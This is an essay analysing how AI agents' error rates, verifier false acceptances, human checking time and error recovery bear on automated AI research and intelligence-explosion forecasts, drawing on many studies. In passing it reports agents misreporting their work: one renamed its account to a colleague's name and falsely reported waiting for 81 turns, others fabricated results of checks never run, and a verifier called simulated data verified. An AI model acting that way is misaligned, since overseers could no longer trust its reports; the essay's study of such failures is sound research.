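Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used its original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which solutions were correct. Solutions that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Many of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, even with unlimited attempts. If accepting a wrong program did four times as much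 harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best policy was to stop after at most five attempts, even if attempts were free. The models are now old and the problems small, so the exact numbers matter less than the ceiling on accuracy, which applies to any model and any verifier that accepts some wrong solutions.

Iyengar extends the analysis to a limited number of attempts and to verifiers that also reject right solutions. If an attempt is both right and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s, then N attempts yield a right, accepted solution with probability

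(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second shows how quickly extra attempts approach it. False rejections do the most harm when there are few attempts. In one data set of attempted repairs to real software, an agent fixed 32.5% of problems with one attempt each. Screening those attempts with a model lowered the share to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them.

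Adding more judges does not reliably solve this. Iyengar proves that a majority vote among several judges raises the ceiling only if it increases the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance rate of wrong ones. Using nine calls to model judges instead of one improved results by up to 4.8 percentage points on difficult science questions, but not at all on mathematics problems, where a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

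### Work that nobody can split or undo

Some research does not divide into short, checkable segments. If only the final result shows whether a training method works, the shortest checkable segment is the whole experiment. In the 400-step example, checking only at the midpoint and the end takes 46 times as many steps as checking every ten steps. Long stretches of work are also harder to inspect. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at locating the first error in the longest quarter of agents' runs.

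Retrying also helps only if the new attempt can differ from the failed one. If an agent misreads an instruction the same way every time, a perfect verifier rejects every attempt and the task stalls. If the verifier instead passes 10% of faulty attempts at random, retrying until one passes means accepting the same mistake after ten tries on average.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state may not remove the cause of an error either. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through, long before its effect was visible. They judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

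Some actions also change things outside the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

### Is a better model a better checker?

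The optimistic view depends on verification improving as models do. If a better model makes fewer errors and also misses a smaller share of the ones it makes, the two gains multiply. The figures below show how long a task could be and still succeed half the time, with a check every ten steps.

| Per-step error rate | Faulty segments that pass the check | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
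| 2% | all (no check) | 34 steps |
| 2% | 10% | 310 steps |
| 1% | 10% | 660 steps |
| 1% | 5% | 1,310 steps |
| 1% | 20% | 330 steps |

If the agent's error rate halves and the verifier still accepts a tenth of faulty segments, the agent can handle tasks about twice as long. We can then treat the gap between generation and checking as constant, although the verifier may have had to improve to maintain that rate, because a better model's remaining mistakes can be harder to spot. If the false acceptance rate also halves, checking has improved more than generation, and the agent can handle tasks about four times as long. If the false acceptance rate doubles instead, checking has become worse relative to generation, and the better model can handle almost no longer tasks than before.

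There are good reasons to expect checking to stay ahead of errors on some tasks. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and that a website can take engineers years to build but little time to try out. The AI researcher Jan Leike argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people struggle to find bugs in a large codebase but can much more easily confirm a bug that a second model points out.

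These examples are easy to check because all the evidence is available. A completed Sudoku grid contains everything needed to judge it, and a single confirmed bug proves that a program is faulty. It is much harder to show that a program has no bugs left, or that no test question has leaked into the training data. A checker has to make this harder kind of judgement to avoid accepting faulty work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano to whether checking is generally easy, which would make delegating work broadly viable.

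A fixed verifier can accept a larger share of wrong answers as the models it checks improve. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the benchmark's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes few wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass. If the verifier is a model that gives scores, raising the pass mark can help. Iyengar found that when the mark was reset for each generator, the stronger generator's wrong answers were no longer accepted more often. A test suite that only passes or fails work has no pass mark to raise, so someone has to write harder tests.

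The evidence on models as verifiers is mixed. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that, for some checking methods, the relative gap between generation and checking grew with the computing power used to train a model, but the absolute gap did not. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), models that are better at solving problems are also better at checking answers to problems of medium difficulty, but this advantage levels off on hard ones. That matters because people tend to give better models harder work. *ReFlect* (2026), whose tests included a 70-billion-parameter model, reports false-positive rates of 76% to 98% for nine ways of checking long reasoning. A verifier that bad would barely improve the chance of completing the 400-step task.

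When one model checks another's work, the check could also become less independent as both models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more.

Checking is most likely to keep pace when it uses evidence that does not depend on the generator's judgement. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, however capable the model that wrote it, although someone must still check that the theorem is the intended one. Running a program on new data can expose a mistake that two models would both miss when reading the code. Better tools can also improve checking without a better model. *VeriHarness* (2026) used the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to do long office-style tasks and to check them, but gave the checker its own workspace, tools for gathering evidence and reusable instructions. Choosing and revising answers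 this way raised scores by 6.7 and 8.9 percentage points on two of the five benchmarks. Such tools help less in deciding whether a research question deserves a month of computing time, because the evidence that would settle it does not exist until the experiment has been run.

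## How an error rate translates into research speed

Easy checks can make unreliable agents useful, but many of those checks take people's time. That time matters because, under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that nobody speeds up limit how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose agents take over 80% of a team's work, measured in the hours people used to spend on it, and do it 20 times faster. Of every 100 hours, 20 stay as they were and the other 80 shrink to 4, so the team needs 24 hours and works about 4.2 times faster.

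Now suppose that each delegated hour also needs 0.15 hours (nine minutes) of human checking. That adds 12 hours, and the speed-up falls to 2.8. In general, if agents take over a share f of the work and do it s times faster, and each delegated hour needs v hours of checking, the speed-up is

1/((1 − f) + f/s + f × v).

| Checking per delegated hour | 80% delegated, 20 times faster | 95% delegated, 100 times faster | Everything delegated and done instantly |
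|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 16.8 | no limit |
| 3 minutes | 3.6 | 9.3 | 20 |
| 9 minutes | 2.8 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 15 minutes | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |

For the team that delegates 80% of its work, checking takes longer than the agents' own work once it exceeds three minutes per delegated hour. Above 15 minutes, it also takes longer than the work people kept for themselves, and at 57 minutes it cancels the speed-up. Checking also reduces the benefit of better agents. The second team's speed-up is four times the first's if nobody checks the work, but if each delegated hour needs half an hour of checking, it is only 1.9, compared with 1.6 for the first team.

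A higher error rate means more failed attempts to review. If reviewing one attempt takes a fraction c of the time a person would need for the task, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, a finished task needs 1/p reviews on average, so v = c/p. Nine minutes of review for each hour a person would need could mean that each review takes six minutes and the agent succeeds two times in three. An agent that never failed would still need six minutes of review per hour, unless people reviewed only some of its work or found a faster way to check it.

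These figures cover only labour, but research also needs computing power. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) raises labour and computing power each to an exponent, multiplies the results, and puts labour's share of the exponents' sum between 0.12 and 0.35. If the exponents are 0.35 for labour and 0.65 for computing, and computing power stays fixed, making labour 4.2 times faster multiplies research output by 1.65, and making it 2.8 times faster multiplies output by 1.43. Checking time then matters less than the table suggests, but errors that spoil experiments matter more because they waste computing power. Spoiling a quarter of the experiments would cut output by 17%, as much as losing 41% of the labour.

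### When every part must work

Amdahl's law assumes that the finished parts work together. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, drops that assumption. In the model, the failure of any one step makes the whole process fail, as David Autor explains in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

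Because the qualities of the parts multiply, one weak part greatly lowers the quality of the whole, and improving it is worth more when the other parts are better. Ten parts that each work 90% of the time produce a working whole 35% of the time. Raising one of them to 99% adds 3.5 percentage points, but the same improvement adds 8.2 points if the other nine are already at 99%. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to automation and adds that workers can spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. A researcher who no longer writes code could put those hours into experimental design, where better work is now worth more.

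*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) works out how a firm should divide a chain of steps between people and AI. AI can carry out several consecutive steps while a person checks only the last result and has the AI try again if it is wrong. If one check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q1, q2 and so on, the expected checking time is t divided by the product of those probabilities.

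This can make it worthwhile to give AI a step it does badly. In one example, reading the times as minutes, three steps would take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Assigning each step separately to whichever option takes less human time requires 35.4 minutes of it in total, because checking the first step on its own takes as long as doing it. Giving all three to AI requires only 15.6 minutes, even though about three attempts in four fail, because each final check takes four minutes.

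The formula also implies that halving the error rate can halve the checking per step. If every step has the same small error rate e and one check takes the same time however long the chain, checking per step is lowest for chains of about 1/e steps. Such a chain succeeds only 37% of the time, so it needs 2.7 checks on average. People therefore make 2.7 checks per 100 steps at a 1% error rate, and per 200 steps at 0.5%.

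Progress may be uneven, though. Demirer and colleagues find that better AI can bring little benefit until it is good enough for firms to reorganise their work around longer chains. Their model also assumes that AI attempts are free and that the final check catches every failure. Both assumptions are reasonable for a short report, but doubtful for an experiment that uses a week of computing and can score well even when its test set is spoiled.

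### When only the best result counts

In a search, by contrast, a team tries many ideas, discards the failures and keeps the best result. If one idea in 50 works, finding a good one takes 50 attempts on average, and the 49 failures do not make the successful idea any worse. If each check takes ten minutes, the search needs about eight hours of checking. If each check takes a month of computing, testing the ideas one at a time takes more than four years. A team can therefore tolerate a low success rate only when each check takes little time and computing.

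Errors in the checks themselves do more damage. If forty variants of a training method are equally good but their scores vary by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Retesting the winner on new questions shows that its score was inflated, unless the new questions have the same fault as the old ones. Mistakes can also make a team discard good ideas. If bugs spoil one in five tests of good ideas, the team must try 25% more ideas to find as many good ones, which is a modest amount of extra work if ideas are plentiful.

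Some research tasks are mostly searches, because an automatic measurement ranks the attempts within minutes or hours. Examples are making a program run faster on a chip, tuning the settings of a training run and finding better prompts. Looking for a better model architecture is also a search, but it takes more compute because a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one. Choosing a research programme is like a search in which each check takes months and people can dispute the score.

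Datasets, test sets and the software that runs experiments are closer to chains, because a fault in one part can spoil everything built on it. The main training run is the longest chain. If it combines 30 accepted changes and each has a 2% chance of containing a hidden fault, the chance that the run has none is only about 55%.

Most projects combine chains and searches. In the earlier example of the week-long assignment, comparing forty training variants was a search, but it relied on a chain of data preparation steps that had already gone wrong. Agents can therefore make many mistakes within a search without slowing research much, as long as the chain it depends on is correct.

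### When the loop accelerates and when it dies out

So far we have assumed that the agents don't improve. But faster research could produce a better model, which would make fewer errors and speed up research again. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how much more research the next improvement requires.

The team in the earlier example needs 36 hours for what used to take 100: 20 hours of undelegated work, 4 hours of agents' work and 12 hours of checking. A new model that only halves the agents' time makes the team 6% faster. If the model also halves the checking needed per delegated hour, the team becomes 29% faster. If agents can also take over half of the undelegated work, the team becomes 89% faster. If the next improvement needs 50% more research than this one did, it would take less time than this one only with the 89% gain.

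If people always spend nine minutes checking each hour of delegated work, research can never go more than 6.7 times faster. Each new model then adds less speed than the one before, and the gain is eventually outweighed as ideas get harder to find. If checking time falls by a third with each model, and the work left to people shrinks as quickly, this limit disappears. The loop therefore depends more on whether the amount of checking keeps falling than on how much people do today.

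Forecasters summarise the contest in a number called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, model progress after AI has fully automated AI research, with computing power held constant. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes

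2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much extra parallel research effort helps. With p at 0.5 for illustration, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last if r is 1.2, and 109% as long if r is 0.8. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in work published by Epoch AI, estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite those estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) and calculate that if r stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

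In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine the loop before full automation. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, the loop sustains its own acceleration if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. That would mean the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though they think this figure is rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

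Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, in which AI accelerates some parts of research until the other parts limit progress. If the compute used for training is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them, even unlimited progress on that one would only halve the total. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in running finished models more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing architectures. A spurt could therefore look like the start of an explosion while hard-to-check work barely speeds up.

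### Where errors enter the forecasts

None of the main feedback models has an explicit term for the agents' error rate. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. The model assumes no human bottlenecks after full automation, including pauses to help people understand what the AI has done. Full automation in this model means replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. A replaced researcher who stayed on as a checker would have four seconds to check each hour's worth of work.

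Errors could still affect the model's other parameters. Copies that share mistakes would add less than independent researchers, lowering p, and spoiled experiments would reduce the useful computing power. Estimates of r come from the record of human researchers, so they already include the effect of errors those researchers made and repaired. Applying those estimates to AI researchers assumes that they are no worse at avoiding and repairing errors. It is also uncertain what the record measures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data instead of new algorithms. If so, progress depends heavily on a part of research where errors are easy to miss.

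METR's simpler model assumes that people do only the tasks AI cannot, so labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks automated. The model's estimate of f was 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2, and its median date for 99% automation is mid-2032. This assumes that automated tasks never delay the others. At 99% the formula gives a hundredfold speed-up, but only if agents also do nearly all the checking. If people still spent nine minutes checking each hour of delegated work, the speed-up would be 6.3.

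The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now relies mainly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Time spent on checking and repairs lowers uplift, so a good measurement of it already includes the time lost to errors. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gives median estimates that uplift is 2 and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Coding is fully automated at an uplift of about 20, which this trend would reach in about 21 months. People could then spend at most three minutes on coding that would take an hour without AI. Another forecaster in the group warns that the trend could slow if agents' "epistemics and alignment" improve more slowly than their technical skill.

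AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on research taste for the period after coding is automated. Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Misreading an experiment would count as poor taste, because it lowers the value of the computing used to run it. If only taste improved, progress would accelerate in 38% of simulations run with one forecaster's parameters, and in the median case each doubling would take 20% longer than the last.

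### The forecasters' cases and the replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped run the six-day trial of research agents, emphasise bottlenecks that nobody can see yet. They note in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that until companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, few people realised how much these would need new energy infrastructure. They accept that progress can be fast on narrow tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient, but do not expect this to produce explosive progress. Toner and colleagues describe a related possibility, the "expanding pie", in which each round of automation reveals new kinds of work that only people can do. In that case, progress could still be rapid, but people would remain central to it.

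The usual reply is that Amdahl's law limits the speed-up only while the human share of the work stays fixed. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could trigger an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. The reply therefore shows that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion, but not that the remaining ones will be overcome in time.

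Writers on the economics of agents argue that human checking, not computing, is the main cost of long tasks, and that better chips do not make it cheaper. Suppose a task would take a person 40 hours, and each attempt by an agent takes 8 hours to review. An agent that succeeds one time in three needs 24 hours of review per success, which still saves time. One that succeeds one time in six needs 48 hours, which is longer than the person would take alone. Even if the agent is free to run, delegation saves labour only when its success rate is higher than the review time divided by the time a person would need for the task.

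This argument is hard to rebut when a person must study every attempt in full, but that often isn't necessary. If automatic tests reject four in five failures and no successes, the weaker agent needs only 16 hours of human review per success. A more reliable agent also needs fewer attempts per success. The argument is therefore strongest for work that has no good automatic test. For other work, its strength depends on how measured checking times change from one generation of models to the next.

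The case for rapid acceleration does not require perfect agents. Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. If errors wasted a steady quarter of the progress, the median speedup would fall to 6 but r would not change. Their case is weaker if errors grow with the scale of the work, or if companies insist that people understand each result before building on it.

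The forecasters' own revisions partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. An earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research and left out the computing needed for experiments. Including that computing was enough to delay the forecast for superhuman coding by about a year. In 2026 the group also added the time needed to train each new model, which slowed the predicted take-off, and one forecaster now gives a 25% chance that unknown delays will make the take-off last at least six months. Other evidence, however, has moved the forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

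## Controlled experiments on errors and recovery

Any estimate of how much errors slow research needs both an error rate and a recovery rate. Benchmark results do not separate the two, because long benchmark tasks differ from short ones in more than length. Controlled experiments come closer to separating them because they change one thing at a time.

### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words, and kept it in view throughout. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

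Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families attempted this task. They had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The larger models stayed accurate for much longer than the smaller ones, although most of the models were equally good at a single turn.

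The error rate per turn also rose during a run, although one early mistake could not make later turns count as errors. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

There were two likely causes. The models might perform worse when their *context*, the text they take as input, is long, or their own earlier mistakes in that text might lead them to make more. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

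Both causes mattered. Even with a flawless history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more wrong answers the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them. Razied's chess example in the 2023 debate, where a model carries on as if it had captured the queen, rested on a similar idea.

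Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

Explicit reasoning made the bigger difference. When the Qwen3 models could reason in writing before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right instead of for continuing the text plausibly. It may also help that the models' input no longer includes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work through each turn afresh.

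This result weakens the case that errors inevitably cause more errors, but it does not show that models recover from them. A model that adds the right number to a wrong total scores perfectly on accuracy per turn and still finishes with the wrong answer. In terms of the three-state model of sound, contaminated and failed runs, reasoning stopped old errors from causing new ones, but the experiment did not measure how often models corrected old errors.

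Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested completed no more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176. If errors came at a constant rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4's about one in 1,900. All three models date from 2025.

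To see whether self-conditioning happens outside the laboratory, Sinha and colleagues read through annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). These shares are only suggestive. Nobody planted the errors, so an agent may also have repeated a mistake because it did not know how to do the task.

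### How fast success falls with length

Two studies from 2026 vary the length of more realistic tasks. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need to do them. They ran ten open-weight models (those whose developers publish the parameters) three times on each task under two set-ups, for 23,392 runs in total.

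Their own averages do not support their conclusion that success falls faster than geometrically (faster than p^n), which they take as a sign that one error makes the next more likely. They treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. The table continues the doubling to the longest group. Its last row applies p^n to each model separately and then averages the results, which is the fairer test because the models differ so much.

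| | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs | up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
| Assumed relative length | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Average success observed | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |
| p^n from the average | 76% | 58% | 34% | 11% |
| p^n model by model | 76% | 62% | 46% | 29% |

Six of the ten models did worse than p^n on medium tasks, but eight did better on long tasks and all ten did better on very long ones, one of them only barely. Khanal and colleagues give two examples that are correct but unrepresentative. One is Mistral Nemo, which succeeded at 12% of medium tasks, where p^n predicts 29%. The assumed task lengths also favor their claim. A very long task takes a person at least 24 times as long as a short one, and at that ratio p^n predicts an average success rate of about 9%.

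The slow decline does not show that the models repaired their errors, because the long tasks were not just longer versions of the short ones. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, while software tasks that take a person equally long need 15 to 25. As tasks got longer, average scores, which included credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Much of the fall in software came from weaker models. The three strongest completed 75% to 82% of the long and very long software tasks.

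*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* controls the number of steps directly. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks: keeping account balances, tracking a variable, applying a series of edits to a string, and using tool calls to follow a hidden chain of links. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third.

The scoring may partly explain this apparent self-conditioning. One misapplied edit leaves every later string wrong, so if the scoring compares each string with the true one, accuracy falls during the run even if the model makes new mistakes at a constant rate. It is unclear from the description of the method whether later steps inherit earlier errors in this way.

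The link-following task gives better evidence of a rising hazard, because it records only whether the agent reached the end. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two or four links, and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. If the hazard were constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with sixteen links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. The samples are small, though, and another model's success rate rose from 7% with four links to 33% with sixteen.

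The study's forecast for longer tasks is harder to accept. It reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step, which implies a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but it projects 42% for eight steps and 24% for a hundred. One would expect a decline this slow from averaging over very different models and tasks, some of them almost perfectly reliable, and a single reliability figure cannot describe such a mixture.

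Results are also mixed on whether agents do better with less of their history. Showing models only the most recent turns helped them stay accurate for longer in the running-sum task, but in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. A likely reason for the difference is that the latest total in a running sum contains everything needed for the next addition, so nothing useful is lost. A research project can rarely be summarized so compactly, and an agent that forgets its mistakes may also forget what it learned from them. Khanal and colleagues also tested giving agents a notepad whose contents stayed in view. On the longer tasks, it lowered six models' scores and improved none.

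### What older models and small puzzles can show

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Khanal and colleagues used only open-weight models, and the three proprietary models in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which were small and cheap even when new. The lengths at which these models failed are therefore weak evidence of how long a current agent can work.

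Findings about causes may stay valid longer, but they also need retesting. Self-conditioning, for example, disappeared when models from the same family used explicit reasoning. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of the technology.

Artificial tasks can make agents look worse or better than they are. An agent asked to add two thousand numbers outside the experiment would write a short program, so its reliability at mental arithmetic would hardly matter. But artificial tasks are also easier than research in some ways, because they come with complete instructions and one right answer at each step, whereas a researcher has to decide which comparison to run and whether a surprising score is a discovery or a bug.

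Researchers can still find artificial tasks that challenge a current model, such as the calculations with very large numbers that Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra. These experiments can show how errors spread and what stops them. But the error rate depends on the task the experimenter picks, so estimating the rate in AI research requires watching agents do that research.

### Where errors enter and what could catch them

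Studies of real failures are more realistic than controlled experiments but less controlled. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in which agents were answering questions or writing programs in teams. The most common first fault, in 42% of runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information to make the right one. In another 26%, an agent first went wrong by making something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never run, and in 11%, by misreading or ignoring an observation.

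For each run, Wang and colleagues assessed which kinds of control could have both detected the first fault and acted on it. More than one kind could qualify for the same run.

| Control | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
| Fixed terms for the task, agreed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the files or web pages they describe | 43% |
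| A rule for stopping work that is going nowhere | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |
| Saving and restoring earlier states | 1% |

The last figure is low, even though restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the runs, because a saved state does not reveal that anything has gone wrong. Something else must first detect the fault. Tests score low partly because many tasks were questions about the web, which had no test suite. They should do better on code.

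The percentages are a language model's judgements about what might have helped. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Wang and colleagues could compare the model's work with human labels for 88 of the runs. In 59% of those, the step the model labelled as the first faulty one was within one step of the one people labelled as the decisive mistake, although the two definitions differ slightly.

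A judge might also fail to act on everything it read. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence against its belief but carried on anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Some of the failures came from software faults rather than the agents' mistakes. One of the two sets of runs in the main collection contained 58 failures, and in 26 of them the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. Anyone who uses such records to estimate error rates will count some software faults as bad reasoning.

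### Correction with and without outside feedback

The simplest way to raise the recovery rate would be to tell a model to check its work. Sinha and colleagues tried this in the running-sum task. At each turn, the model had to check its previous total and recalculate it if necessary before adding the next number.

The Gemma3 models, which also wrote out their reasoning, improved at first. But the checks filled up their context, and their accuracy later collapsed sooner than it would have without checking. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and they often made new arithmetic mistakes while checking the old arithmetic. These results match Chen and colleagues' conclusion from the wider literature that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless it draws on something outside the model.

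Outside feedback can work far better. In the checkpoint experiment by Zhao and colleagues, regular checks by an ordinary program removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's failures. The models and tasks differ from those behind the running-sum result, so this is not a controlled comparison. Also, few research tools can compute the right answer as that program did.

Feedback helps much less when it only signals that something is wrong. In a study by Wang and colleagues, some agents received an alert from a loop detector when they were repeating themselves. They usually made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief that caused the loop, and the loop returned in another form. Similarly, an agent whose training run scores badly could keep adjusting the settings when the fault is in the data.

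### A million steps without an error

Another common suggestion is to split long work into short pieces. Khanal and colleagues estimate this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 80% to 93%, its rate on short tasks. But this assumes the whole task is as likely to succeed as one piece. If eight pieces each succeed 93% of the time and all must be right, the whole succeeds only about 55% of the time. Splitting helps when errors in each piece are corrected before the next one begins.

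*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi as its task. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models that tried to write out a whole solution were reliable only up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

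Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a separate call for every move. Each call included the rules, the disks' positions, the previous move and a method for choosing the next one. If the previous move had not moved the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve that disk. The model returned its move and the resulting positions, which were included in the next call.

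For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Two answers counted as the same only if both the move and the resulting positions matched exactly.

Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

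1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a two-vote lead reduces errors to one decision in a million and gives about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle. A three-vote lead reduces errors to one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. A four-vote lead would give the same chance for a task of a billion steps. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, and the total computation grows as n × ln(n). The votes on a move can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to n.

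The system finished the puzzle without an error, using at least three million calls. It needed very small steps because, if each call returned a long series of moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and the cost per move would grow exponentially with the length of the series. At a 1% error rate, each move would cost about 2.7 times as much in a series of 100 as it would alone, and about 23,000 times as much in a series of 1,000, according to the formula from Meyerson and colleagues.

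This shows that a weak model with a real error rate can complete a very long task. But the puzzle had properties that research usually lacks: the method was known, every step was tiny, a short description of the disks contained everything needed for the next call, and a computer could check whether two answers matched. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only the ability to carry out a plan, not the insight needed to make one.

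They also made a small start on the second with a multiplication trial, in which agents proposed ways to break up the problem and voted on both the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, the system multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. It is still unknown whether important problems can be split this finely.

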